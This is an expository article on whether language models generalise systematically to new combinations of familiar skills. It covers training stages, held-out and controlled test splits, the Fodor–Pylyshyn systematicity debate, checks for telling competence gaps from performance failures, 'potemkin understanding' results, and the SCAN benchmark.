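# Testing whether deployed AI models handle new combinations of what they know

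## A deployed model and its finite training history

Systematic generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements because one has mastered both the elements and the ways of combining them. Researchers have argued since the 1980s over whether neural networks have this ability. The question now matters in practice because companies and private users rely on language models, the programs behind chat assistants and coding tools, for many kinds of work. These models are trained on a very large but finite body of data, and users then give them requests that do not appear in that data.

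Suppose Ana, who works in Lisbon, asks an AI office assistant to book an hour's meeting with a colleague in Toronto, whose working day begins at 9:00, or 14:00 in Lisbon. The only available meeting room costs 150 euros an hour until 15:00 and 240 euros an hour after that, and the company allows no more than 200 euros for a room. The meeting therefore has to run from 14:00 to 15:00. To work this out, the assistant has to convert a time, use the result to pick the right price, and compare that price with the limit. Its language model was almost certainly trained on many examples of time zones, price lists and spending limits, but it may never have been trained on a problem that combines them in this way.

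### From raw text to a working assistant

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set during training. Most developers publish little about training, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the whole process. The largest of the six can serve as an example of the general pattern.

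Pretraining comes first. It adjusts the network's weights to make it better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in stretches of text. The largest K2-Horizon model trained first on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. It then trained with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, such as long documents and records of software agents at work. The family's pretraining data included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, meaning that software produced them. Developers can therefore generate combinations that human writers never wrote down, but the training data still don't cover every combination.

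A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. To change that, developers fine-tune it on demonstrations of the behaviour they want, such as meeting requests paired with correct bookings. Many developers add preference training, in which people choose between pairs of the model's answers and a second model learns to imitate their choices. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' handbook on these later stages, says the weakness of this method is that the second model, when judging answers, can wrongly favour padded or flattering ones.

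Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers does not need a judge. The model attempts a task, a program checks the outcome, and training strengthens whatever led to success. In the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the model earned a reward of 1 if every move in its line matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The same scheme would suit Ana's assistant, since a few lines of code can check whether a slot falls in both people's working hours and whether the room costs 200 euros or less. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers chose training prompts that could all be checked automatically, so that they did not need a learned judge whose errors might obscure the training signal.

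The order of these stages varies. The Mellum 2 team finished with reinforcement learning. The K2-Horizon team ran it earlier, in five separate domains, merged the five resulting models into one, and then looked for remaining problems. Among other things, the merged model had trouble with unfamiliar formats of the harness, the software that passes a model its inputs and tools. The team finished with a round of fine-tuning on demonstrations aimed at these gaps. Such repairs are normal, and they mean that a developer's own tests help determine what the next version trains on. Here, a model's training history means everything from the first token of pretraining to the last of these repairs.

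After training, the weights normally stop changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, with updates in discrete releases. An assistant that recalls Ana's name or reads the company's spending policy is looking up text that accompanies her request, and the conversation doesn't change its weights. Cursor, which makes a code editor, is an exception. It says that most providers train on static data and release a new named model every few months, whereas it updates its own models from users' reactions. For one of its coding models, it describes a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. According to the Initiative, continual learning of this kind has not yet arrived at scale for frontier models, so a tester can usually treat the weights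 as fixed.

A deployed model is a trained model together with its settings, instructions and tools, and two deployed models can share most of their history. Mellum 2 comes in an "Instruct" version and a "Thinking" version, which went through separate fine-tuning and separate reinforcement learning. The Thinking version reasons in working text before it replies. According to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, such models generate and compare several outcomes before they settle on one. For Ana's request, the working text might contain the conversion to 14:00, the price at that hour and the comparison with 200 euros. A model that replies at once has to get all three right without writing them down.

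### Atoms, compounds and held-out tests

The terms "atom" and "compound" help describe what is new about a request. An atom is a basic element of a task, such as a word, a fact, an operation or a skill. In the booking task, the atoms include converting an hour from Toronto time to Lisbon time, reading a price from a list, and comparing a sum with a limit. A compound is a combination of atoms in a particular arrangement. If the room's price depends on the hour, the model has to convert the time before it reads the price. If the price is flat and the budget rule applies only to meetings outside local office hours, the model has to use the same three atoms in a different order. A model could succeed at one of these compounds and fail at the other.

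Whether a combination is new also depends on which part of the model's training one considers. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) describes fine-tuning a chat model, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, on short texts that combined one, two or three language skills, then asking it for texts that combined four or five. The larger combinations were absent from the fine-tuning data, but they may have appeared in the model's pretraining data, which included a vast amount of ordinary prose.

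People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, such as 500 booking requests with known correct answers. Benchmark scores can mislead if the items, or close copies of them, occur in the training history, a problem called contamination. The classic safeguard is a held-out test, whose items the developer keeps out of the training set. With 10,000 logged bookings, a developer could train on 9,000 and test on the other 1,000. In the chess experiments, the pretraining games, training puzzles and 1,480 test puzzles had no board position in common.

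A held-out test of this sort usually draws its items from the same source as the training items, so it checks only whether a model can handle new examples of a familiar kind. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) make this point about standard test sets in language processing in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. The 1,000 held-out bookings are all new as individual requests, but if Ana's company has never met on a day when the room price changed at 15:00, none of them will contain that combination.

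### Why no history covers every combination

A larger training set does not remove the difficulty. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) proposed a test that draws a few language skills at random, such as metaphor or modus ponens (inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P"), and asks a model for a short text on a random topic that uses them all. They noted that the number of possible draws grows quickly. With 1,000 skills, there are about 41 billion different sets of four (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 ÷ 24). A history of 15 trillion tokens, roughly the pretraining of the largest K2-Horizon model, would make 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. If each document displayed exactly one set of four skills and no two displayed the same set, they would cover only 36 per cent of the sets.

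These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has an agreed list of a model's skills, and the assumption of one set per document is too severe. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, treat each piece of text as something that takes several skills at once to understand, which is more realistic and changes the sum a good deal. A document that uses ten skills contains 210 different sets of four. Fifteen billion such documents contain more than three trillion sets of four, enough in principle to cover all 41 billion many times over. The shortage returns as soon as the combinations get slightly larger:

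| Skills combined | Possible sets out of 1,000 skills | Most that 15 billion documents could cover, at one set each | Most they could cover, at ten skills each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 billion | 36% | all |
| 5 | 8.3 trillion | 0.18% | 46% |
| 6 | 1,370 trillion | 0.001% | 0.23% |

Even the right-hand column overstates how many combinations training covered. It assumes that no combination repeats, though real documents often reuse the same ones, and it ignores the order in which skills apply. However, no user will ever want many of the possible combinations. It is safe to conclude only that, for tasks that join more than a handful of elements, a model's reliability cannot come from having seen the combinations in training.

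The same arithmetic can also give evidence that models handle new combinations. Arora and Goyal observe that if the possible combinations far outnumber the training texts, a model that is competent on even a tenth of them must be competent on some that were not in its training data. Yu and colleagues applied this reasoning to GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. Using 101 skills and 100 uncommon topics, they estimated that at least a third of its correct answers with five skills involved a mix of skills and topic absent from its training corpus, and that with six skills the share was above half. They found no comparable evidence for any other model they tried. They could not inspect the corpus, so the GPT-4 estimate depends on assumptions about how often skills and topics appear in text, but it is enough to rule out the idea that such models can only return what they have stored.

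### Two rules that fit the same record

Success on familiar cases would be limited evidence even without contamination, because rules that differ elsewhere can give the same answers on those cases. Suppose that all 10,000 logged bookings link Lisbon and Toronto and date from June and July. A lookup table of every past request and its answer reproduces the record perfectly. So do the rule "add five hours to Toronto time" and the general rule of looking up each city's offset from universal time on the date in question. The table fails at the first request it does not contain, so a held-out test exposes it. "Add five hours" passes that test, because the held-out bookings come from the same two months. But the rule fails in mid-March, when Toronto has moved its clocks forward and Lisbon has not, making the gap four hours. It also gives the wrong time for a colleague in Nairobi.

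A finite set of observations is compatible with more than one rule, and those rules give different answers for cases outside the set. This problem is called underdetermination. Statistical theory does not help much here. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the theory's classical results assume that new data resemble the training data, and that when they do not, there are no guarantees in the general case.

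In one experiment with a simulated robot, a network appears to have learned the wrong rule. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, placed an agent in a virtual room with two objects and trained it to follow instructions such as "find a box" for every object in its vocabulary. For some objects, they also trained it on negative instructions, such as going to whichever object was not a box. With six objects in the negative training, the agent followed those instructions perfectly. On negatives of the remaining objects it scored 40 per cent, worse than guessing, and tended to go straight to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspected, though they did not prove, that it had learned to treat "not a box" as "one of the other objects I have practised negating", which fits all the training cases.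 With 100 objects in the negative training, the score on new ones rose to 78 per cent, while accuracy in training fell slightly, to 91 per cent. More varied training evidently makes wrong rules less likely but does not rule them out.

A training record can also fit several rules equally well, leaving chance to determine which one the model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on a held-out test. Its simplest case is a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the illness's length in days. A transmission rate of 0.5 a day with a five-day illness gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does a rate of 0.4 with a ten-day illness. Data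 from the first weeks cannot distinguish such pairs. Two of the paper's fits matched the early data identically but forecast peaks orders of magnitude apart.

Neural networks behave in much the same way. The team trained 50 image classifiers on the same pictures with the same method, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. How well a model did on the standard test was little guide to how well it did on the pixelated one. The wider spread suggests that the training data did not simply point to the wrong answer, because then every copy would share the defect.

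McCoy and colleagues found an even wider spread, in a task that tests combination. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples, and all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the copies that did relatively well on such pairs as using syntax, and those that did very poorly as using something close to a bag of words, a method that ignores word order.

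These are small models by today's standards, each trained for one task, and newer work suggests that scale helps. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models that differed only in seed. Only the larger models' predictions became more similar again late in training. Agreement was less reliable for rare words than for frequent ones, which is a concern for unusual requests, though the comparison did not examine unusual combinations separately. Models that behave similarly may also work differently inside. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), very small models trained from different seeds learned to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words along much the same course, but the components that mattered most were in different layers depending on the seed.

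Ana's company has one copy of one model, and a score of, say, 95 per cent on last summer's bookings does not show which rule that copy follows. Before trusting it with the autumn's meetings, the company would want to answer three questions. How can a tester build requests that are new combinations for this particular model? Do ordinary benchmarks miss the failures that such requests reveal, or would a model that fails them also score badly on the benchmarks? And which tests can distinguish a real blind spot from a slip, a poor setting or a hard task?

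## What systematic generalisation is, and what counts as a competence gap

Discussions of systematic generalisation usually go back to an argument about human minds. In the 1980s many psychologists adopted small neural networks as models of thinking, an approach called connectionism. The older "classical" view was that a mind works more like a computer program operating on symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) defended the classical view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* by pointing to a property of thought, systematicity, that they believed networks could not explain. People who test language models have borrowed the word, often with a slightly different meaning.

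### The 1988 argument and the replies to it

Any English speaker who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. The ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand others built from the same parts. By contrast, someone who memorises a phrase book can learn the line "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that thought is systematic in the same way, in animals as well as humans. They were prepared to bet that no animal can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but not the one in which the triangle is larger than the square.

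One objection is that Fodor and Pylyshyn treated people's systematicity as obvious. Idioms also break the pattern, since knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket". Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed that example and conceded that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are. But Phillips and Halford, in *Systematicity*, later reported psychological data that they considered strong support for the claim about people, so it seems safe enough as a rough generalisation.

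The argument also requires that this regularity is not an accident and so needs explaining. Fodor and Pylyshyn called a mind made up of, say, seventy-four unrelated thoughts "punctate", and said that a theory which allows such minds has gone badly wrong. A connectionist could simply assume that every network in nature that can represent "a is larger than b" can also represent "b is larger than a". Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this reply and answered that the assumption supplies no mechanism. A more interesting reply is that people learn to be systematic. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni briefly raised this possibility in 2023, suggesting that young children meet many tasks that call for systematic behaviour and learn it from them. If so, much of the explanation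 would lie in the learner's history, which is also where one would look for it in a language model.

Structured symbols offer another explanation. Suppose a system stores the thought that Ann introduced Bill to Claire as I(a, b, c), where I stands for the relation of introducing and the letters for the three people. To build this formula, the system needs the relation and the three names, and with those it can also build I(b, a, c), in which Bill introduces Ann. Likewise, a single operation that replaces a name with "someone" works on every formula of this shape. But a symbolic system can have gaps too. Goodale and Mascarenhas construct one by putting a in one class and b and c in another, then adding a rule that only members of a's class may come first. This allows I(a, b, c) but not I(b, a, c). They argue that such a system needs an extra rule, which somebody would have to justify, so symbolic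 systems are systematic "by default" though not by necessity. That makes the premise a claim about which theory is simpler, and some defenders of the classical view have wanted something firmer.

The last premise is that neural networks are not systematic by default. Fodor and Pylyshyn described a network in which one node stands for the thought that John loves the girl and another for the thought that the girl loves John. The nodes share no parts, even though their labels share words, so a designer can include either node without the other. From this they concluded that the mind is not a network at the level of thoughts, although a network might implement a symbol system, as a computer's circuits run a program.

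This premise has drawn the most criticism. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had made numerous attempts to build networks with structured representations. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out a general method for doing so. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, represents a structure by binding each "filler", such as John, to a "role", such as the one who loves. Fillers and roles are both lists of numbers. To bind a pair, one multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, which gives a grid, and the whole structure is the sum of the grids. As a small illustration, let John be (1, 2), the girl (3, 1), the lover's role (0.6, 0.8) and the loved one's role (0.8, −0.6):

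| Grid | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
| The girl as loved one | 2.4, −1.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Sum: "John loves the girl" | 3.0, −1.0 | 2.0, 1.0 |

No single number in the bottom line of the table stands for John, but he is easy to recover by multiplying each row of the summed grid by the lover's role. The top row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which together make (1, 2), the pair that stands for John. Swapping the two fillers gives "the girl loves John", and the same procedure works on it. A network that works this way has the kind of structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn said networks lacked.

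Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still argued that Smolensky's solution does not work. One complaint from the classical side was that John is not literally a part of the grid, so the grid's structure cannot explain systematicity. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, put the challenge as a dilemma. A network theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a symbol system is no alternative to the classical view. Smolensky accepted that systematicity follows almost automatically from symbols and takes considerable ingenuity to get from a network.

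Theorists of the mind care whether the assistant's network replaces a symbol system or implements one, but the distinction hardly matters to Ana, who wants her meeting booked. The narrower point on which Smolensky and his opponents agreed does matter to her. Nothing in an ordinary network guarantees that if it can handle one arrangement, it can handle the others. Whether a particular trained network has gaps is therefore an empirical question.

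### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

Fodor and Pylyshyn never claimed that networks cannot behave systematically. A system can do so even if nothing in its design requires it, as Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate with a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a is Ann, b is Bill and R means "sees", these are all the ways in which Ann and Bill can see themselves or each other. A table with four entries covers the whole language, so no test of its behaviour could find a gap. But the table doesn't explain why every speaker should have all four sentences, since the other three would still work if the entry for bRa were deleted. In a grammar with two names and one relation, bRa is available as soon as aRb is, unless someone adds a rule to forbid it.

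Goodale and Mascarenhas say that for so small a language the table is probably the most efficient solution. It becomes less efficient as the language grows. With 1,000 names and 100 relations there are 100 million sentences of this form, while a grammar needs only the 1,100 words and one rule. Correct answers on a random sample of those sentences would therefore be good evidence that a model isn't using a plain table, but not that it isn't using a flawed rule of the "add five hours" kind.

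Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, argue that researchers often confuse two kinds of systematicity. Behavioural systematicity means that a model gives the right outputs for new combinations. Representational systematicity means that its internal states have parts that it reuses across combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about representations, but most current benchmarks measure only behaviour.

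How much we can learn about a model's representations from its behaviour depends on the task. If a shortcut can solve the task, neither success nor failure is informative. If the task requires systematic processing, success is evidence of systematic representations, though Vegner and colleagues think proof requires looking inside the network. Failure on such a task is ambiguous, because the model may lack the representations or may have them and not use them. The second happened in a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, which the survey describes. A network learned a task built from hidden variables, and the researchers could read those variables off its internal activity. But it failed on new combinations, and succeeded only when they added a component that took the variables as a direct input.

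The evidence about the internal workings of language models is mixed. Vegner and colleagues cite work that found vectors which sufficiently large models use to bind entities together, a mechanism that resembles Smolensky's roles and fillers. They also cite a network trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn extremely well, but the map that researchers reconstructed from it contained roads that do not exist, and when they forced it to take a detour, the share of valid routes fell dramatically. Someone who tests a deployed model usually cannot inspect its weights, so any explanation of why it succeeds or fails is an inference from its behaviour.

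### Degrees of novelty

For that inference to be strong, the test has to contain combinations that are new in a demanding sense. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, distinguishes three degrees of systematicity, according to how far the test sentences depart from the training sentences.

A network is weakly systematic if it handles new sentences in which every word occupies a position it also occupied in training. After training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can process "Mary loves John". Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences inside other sentences, such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", but only if each word also appeared in the same position in a simple training sentence, as "Tom" does in "Jane saw Tom". A strongly systematic network handles words in positions where it has never encountered them.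 Hadley's example is a child at the zoo who hears her mother say "look at the otter" and "this is an otter". Soon after, she says that this otter is chasing the other one, although she has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence. In the 1994 version of the scale, which Vegner and colleagues use, strong systematicity also covers sentences with embedded clauses.

Hadley applied the scale to a network by St. John and McClelland that was supposed to refute Fodor and Pylyshyn. Its test language had ten nouns and ten verbs, and each sentence consisted of a noun, a verb in the active or passive, and a second noun, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 × 10 = 2,000 sentences. The network trained on 1,750 of them and interpreted 97 per cent of the other 250 correctly. Each noun occupies each position in 200 sentences, so the network would have missed a noun in a given position during training only if all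 200 were among the 250 test items. If St. John and McClelland chose the test items at random, as Hadley thought they had, the chance of this is negligible, so the test could show only weak systematicity.

Ordinary held-out tests share this weakness, because with a random split the common parts have almost certainly appeared in the common positions during training. To get evidence of strong systematicity, a tester has to choose which combinations to leave out of training.

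### Five kinds of test

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, observed that researchers who disagreed about whether networks are "compositional" were often testing different things. They distinguished five of these and tested for each in networks trained on an artificial task of following nested instructions for editing a string of letters, such as "append swap F G H , repeat I J". They avoided ordinary language because a failure there may only mean that the data gave the network no reason to learn the rules, and a success may come from memorisation or rough heuristics.

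| Test | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Does the model combine parts that never occurred together in training? | From "brown dog" and "black cat" to "brown cat" |
| Productivity | Does it handle sequences longer than any in training? | Training on up to eight editing operations, testing on nine or more |
| Substitutivity | Does its answer stay the same when a synonym replaces a part? | An invented word that means the same as "repeat" |
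| Localism | Does it work out each part first, regardless of what surrounds it? | 14 − (2 + 3) comes to the same as 14 − 5 |
| Overgeneralisation | Does it apply a rule to exceptions while it is learning? | A child who says "goed" instead of "went" |

Overgeneralisation is unusual because the errors themselves are evidence that the learner has applied a rule. A child who says "goed" has probably never heard the word and must have used a rule to produce it. Hupkes and colleagues look for such errors while the network is still training, before it has memorised the exceptions, so this form of the test cannot be run on a finished model.

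Substitutivity and localism are reasonable demands in arithmetic and string editing, but natural language does not always meet them. "Plato was bald" and "baldness was an attribute of Plato" mean the same, but the second cannot replace the first in "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald". Context often settles what a phrase means, so a model that interpreted every phrase in isolation would often misinterpret text. When a model's answer changes with a rewording or a new context, the tester therefore has to check whether the correct answer has changed too.

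Researchers still use the scheme. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models (2025)* reports four of the five tests and leaves out localism, because its models compute locally by construction. It scores a model by combining the drop from training accuracy to test accuracy with the training accuracy. If it used only the drop, a model that did equally badly on familiar and unfamiliar items would appear to generalise perfectly.

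None of the five tests measures robustness to typing errors, which people sometimes confuse with generalisation to new combinations. If Ana types "Torotno", her request contains the same atoms in the same arrangement, and the assistant only has to recognise a misspelled word. A model could handle every misspelling and still read the wrong price whenever the price depends on a converted time. The substitutivity test comes closest, but it uses synonyms, which are correct expressions, whereas a typo is an error the model has to correct.

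### When a failure is a competence gap

A wrong answer on one of these tests can have more than one cause. Linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what a speaker does on a particular occasion, and Vegner and colleagues point out that the distinction between representation and behaviour comes from this one. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about when infants grasp that a hidden object still exists, partly because a child may fail the test out of distraction or lack of interest. Goodale and Mascarenhas suggest that an adult might stumble over "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" after an unpleasant experience with a man named Bill, which would not be evidence about their grammar.

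They cite the psychologist Chaz Firestone's 2020 work on competence and performance to suggest that a network, too, might be competent and still perform badly. This is a fair point, but without an agreed way to tell the two apart, a defender can attribute any failure to performance. (Goodale and Mascarenhas avoided this problem in their own experiments by testing the version of Lake and Baroni's network that its makers had reported as perfectly systematic.) For a deployed model, four checks can distinguish competence failures from performance failures in most cases.

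First, the failure should recur. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a task 60 per cent of the time will fail three attempts in a row about one time in sixteen. Twenty failures in a row are much stronger evidence, since a model with a success rate of 14 per cent or more would produce them less than one time in twenty. The attempts should also use different items of the same kind, or the tester learns only about one item.

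The model should also have mastered the parts. If the assistant cannot convert Toronto time at all, its failure to book the room is not evidence about its ability to combine skills. Even small error rates on the parts can explain failures on the whole task. A model that gets each of three steps right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will complete all three about 86 per cent of the time, so a score of 86 per cent on the whole task does not indicate any extra difficulty in combining the steps.

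The third check is fair elicitation. Elicitation means the prompts, settings, reasoning budget and number of attempts a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. Help is fair if it does not supply part of the solution. For example, it is fair to let the assistant write out its steps, but not to remind it that the room price changes at 15:00. If the failure disappears with fair help, the model had the ability and the original setting hid it. Ana's company will still see the failure if it runs the assistant in that setting, but it can fix this without a new model.

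Finally, the answer has to be wrong, not just written in a form the grader rejects. An automatic grader that expects "14:00" may reject "2 pm". Vegner and colleagues describe a less trivial case, in which Wu and colleagues (2023) revised COGS, a test where models translate sentences into logical formulas. They removed irrelevant symbols from the required output and changed other details of its form without changing what the formulas meant. The same kinds of model then did much better on sentences with new structures, so some of their apparent inability to generalise had come from the notation.

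*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) opens with a case that is hard to judge by these checks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme. Asked to write to that scheme, it supplied words that did not rhyme. When the researchers asked about the result, it seemed to recognise that they didn't.

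The grading is reliable, since anyone can hear whether two words rhyme. GPT-4o could state the scheme and judge a rhyme, but writing a stanza also requires finding a word that rhymes and makes sense in its place, which the exchange does not test separately. One exchange also cannot establish that the failure recurs. In the researchers' wider data, GPT-4o failed 38 per cent of the tasks that asked it to produce an example of a concept it had defined correctly, so it succeeded more often than not. Elicitation is the most doubtful point. A model that can spot a bad rhyme afterwards might well fix it if allowed to check and revise its draft, and that would be fair help. The exchange therefore records a real and odd error but does not show a competence gap. To show one, a tester would need perhaps twenty stanzas, a separate test of finding rhymes, and a condition in which the model may revise.

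### Success without competence

Mancoridis and colleagues examined the opposite mistake, crediting a model with an ability because it passed a test. Comparative psychologists made this mistake with animals. In one classic task, an animal looks at a pair of items, such as two red shapes, and then chooses between a pair that is also alike and a pair that is not. Success seemed to show that the animal understood "same" and "different". Vegner and colleagues recount later experiments which found that some animals were responding only to how varied the items were.

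Exams written for people may not show whether a language model understands a subject. An exam samples a tiny part of a subject, and it works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can expose the error. Mancoridis and colleagues treat a person's or a model's grasp of a concept as a function that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, with exactly one correct function. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they have the correct function. If models can misunderstand in ways that people do not, a model may pass the keystone and still have the wrong function. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the façades that were supposed to pass for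 real villages.

Their main experiment used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias, then to judge whether an example fitted each concept, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. Experts, the researchers or a program marked the answers, depending on the subject. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When they did, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them.

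The figure of 0.55 is twice the models' error rate. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no judgements wrong, so the researchers doubled the rate to make 1 correspond to guessing. The models misjudged about 27 per cent of the examples, which is still a lot for concepts they had just defined.

The team also looked for internal contradictions. They had a model produce an example or deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result fitted the concept. On the same doubled scale, disagreement ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. A third procedure needed no human graders. When a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them and mark its own answers. They also had it write slightly wrong answers and mark those. The rate of unexpected marks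 was 0.62, or about 31 per cent before doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, since a model that wrongly rejects its own correct answer has also shown a misunderstanding, and errors that it wrongly accepts go uncounted. In one of their examples, a model correctly identifies two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers as third cousins, then rejects its own answer. But an unexpected mark can also come from a slip, an ambiguous question or a failed attempt to write a wrong answer, so the figure is a lower bound only if all of these count as misunderstanding.

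Mancoridis and colleagues raise two objections to their main experiment. The first is that a correct definition may be too weak a keystone, because a student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. They therefore simulated stricter keystones, which also required several correct judgements of examples, and found that these predicted later success only modestly better. The second objection is that people might fail the same tasks. They answer this qualitatively, with examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. A measured score from people who had given correct definitions would be more convincing, because the inference depends on such people being able to apply what they define. The lack of such a score matters most for psychological biases, where the examples were posts from an online forum and the correct answer was an expert's judgement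 about, for instance, whether the writer had fallen for the sunk cost fallacy, since sensible people could disagree about some of those judgements.

The four checks apply here too. An average failure rate of 40 per cent could come from a model that can never use four concepts in ten or from one that uses all of them unreliably, and only the first has competence gaps in the strict sense. The contradictions between a model's own answers suggest that unreliability causes at least some of the failures. Lack of room to reason does not seem to explain all of them, since DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had failure rates of 0.47, 0.39 and 0.52, no better overall than the other models. All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their rates should not be read as estimates for 2026 models.

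## Tests in which the training set is known

A tester who wants to choose which combinations to leave out of training needs control of the training set, and usually gets it by training a network from scratch on a small artificial task. The tester includes every atom of the task in training but reserves certain compounds for the test. This is called a controlled split. For the booking task, the training set could include requests that need a time conversion and requests in which the room price depends on the hour, while every request that needs both would go into the test. If the model then handles the training compounds but fails the reserved ones, the tester can rule out a missing atom as the cause.

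### SCAN and the word "jump"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced the test that began the modern line of this work. In SCAN, a network receives a command in simplified English and has to produce the matching sequence of actions. "Jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, four times over. The language has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the leading method for machine translation. They divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways, and the best version's average score depended heavily on the division:

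| Commands reserved for the test | Best average score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Every command that needs more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Every compound that contains "turn left" (training showed it only alone) | 90.3% |
| Every compound that contains "jump" (training showed it only alone) | 1.2% |

On the random split, a network trained on only 4 per cent of the commands got about 93 per cent of the rest right. But most commands consist of two shorter ones joined by "and" or "after", and even when the network trained on only 2 per cent of the commands, every shorter command in the test had also occurred in training. The network only had to join familiar parts, which is weak systematicity on Hadley's scale.

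The length split tests productivity. The networks failed partly because they ended their answers too early. When Lake and Baroni forced each answer to have the right length, the best score rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent. No real user would supply the right length, and even with it, about two commands in five were still wrong.

"Jump" and "turn left" both appeared in training only as single commands, but the network had also practised the left-turn action inside longer sequences, because commands such as "walk left" require it. It had practised the jump action only on its own. Lake and Baroni then added some compounds with "jump" to the training set. The network got 38.3 per cent of the remaining compounds right after training with eight of them, 77.8 per cent with 16, and 88.4 per cent with 32. A learner that had mastered "twice" as a rule would need none of these examples. The network improved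 gradually, as one would expect if it relied on similarity to what it had practised.

Even the successful case, the "turn left" test, had odd errors. In a typical run, the network made 45 mistakes, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A small translation experiment had a similar result. After 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with its French translation, a network correctly translated only one of eight sentences like "he is not daxy". It translated all eight correctly with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions.

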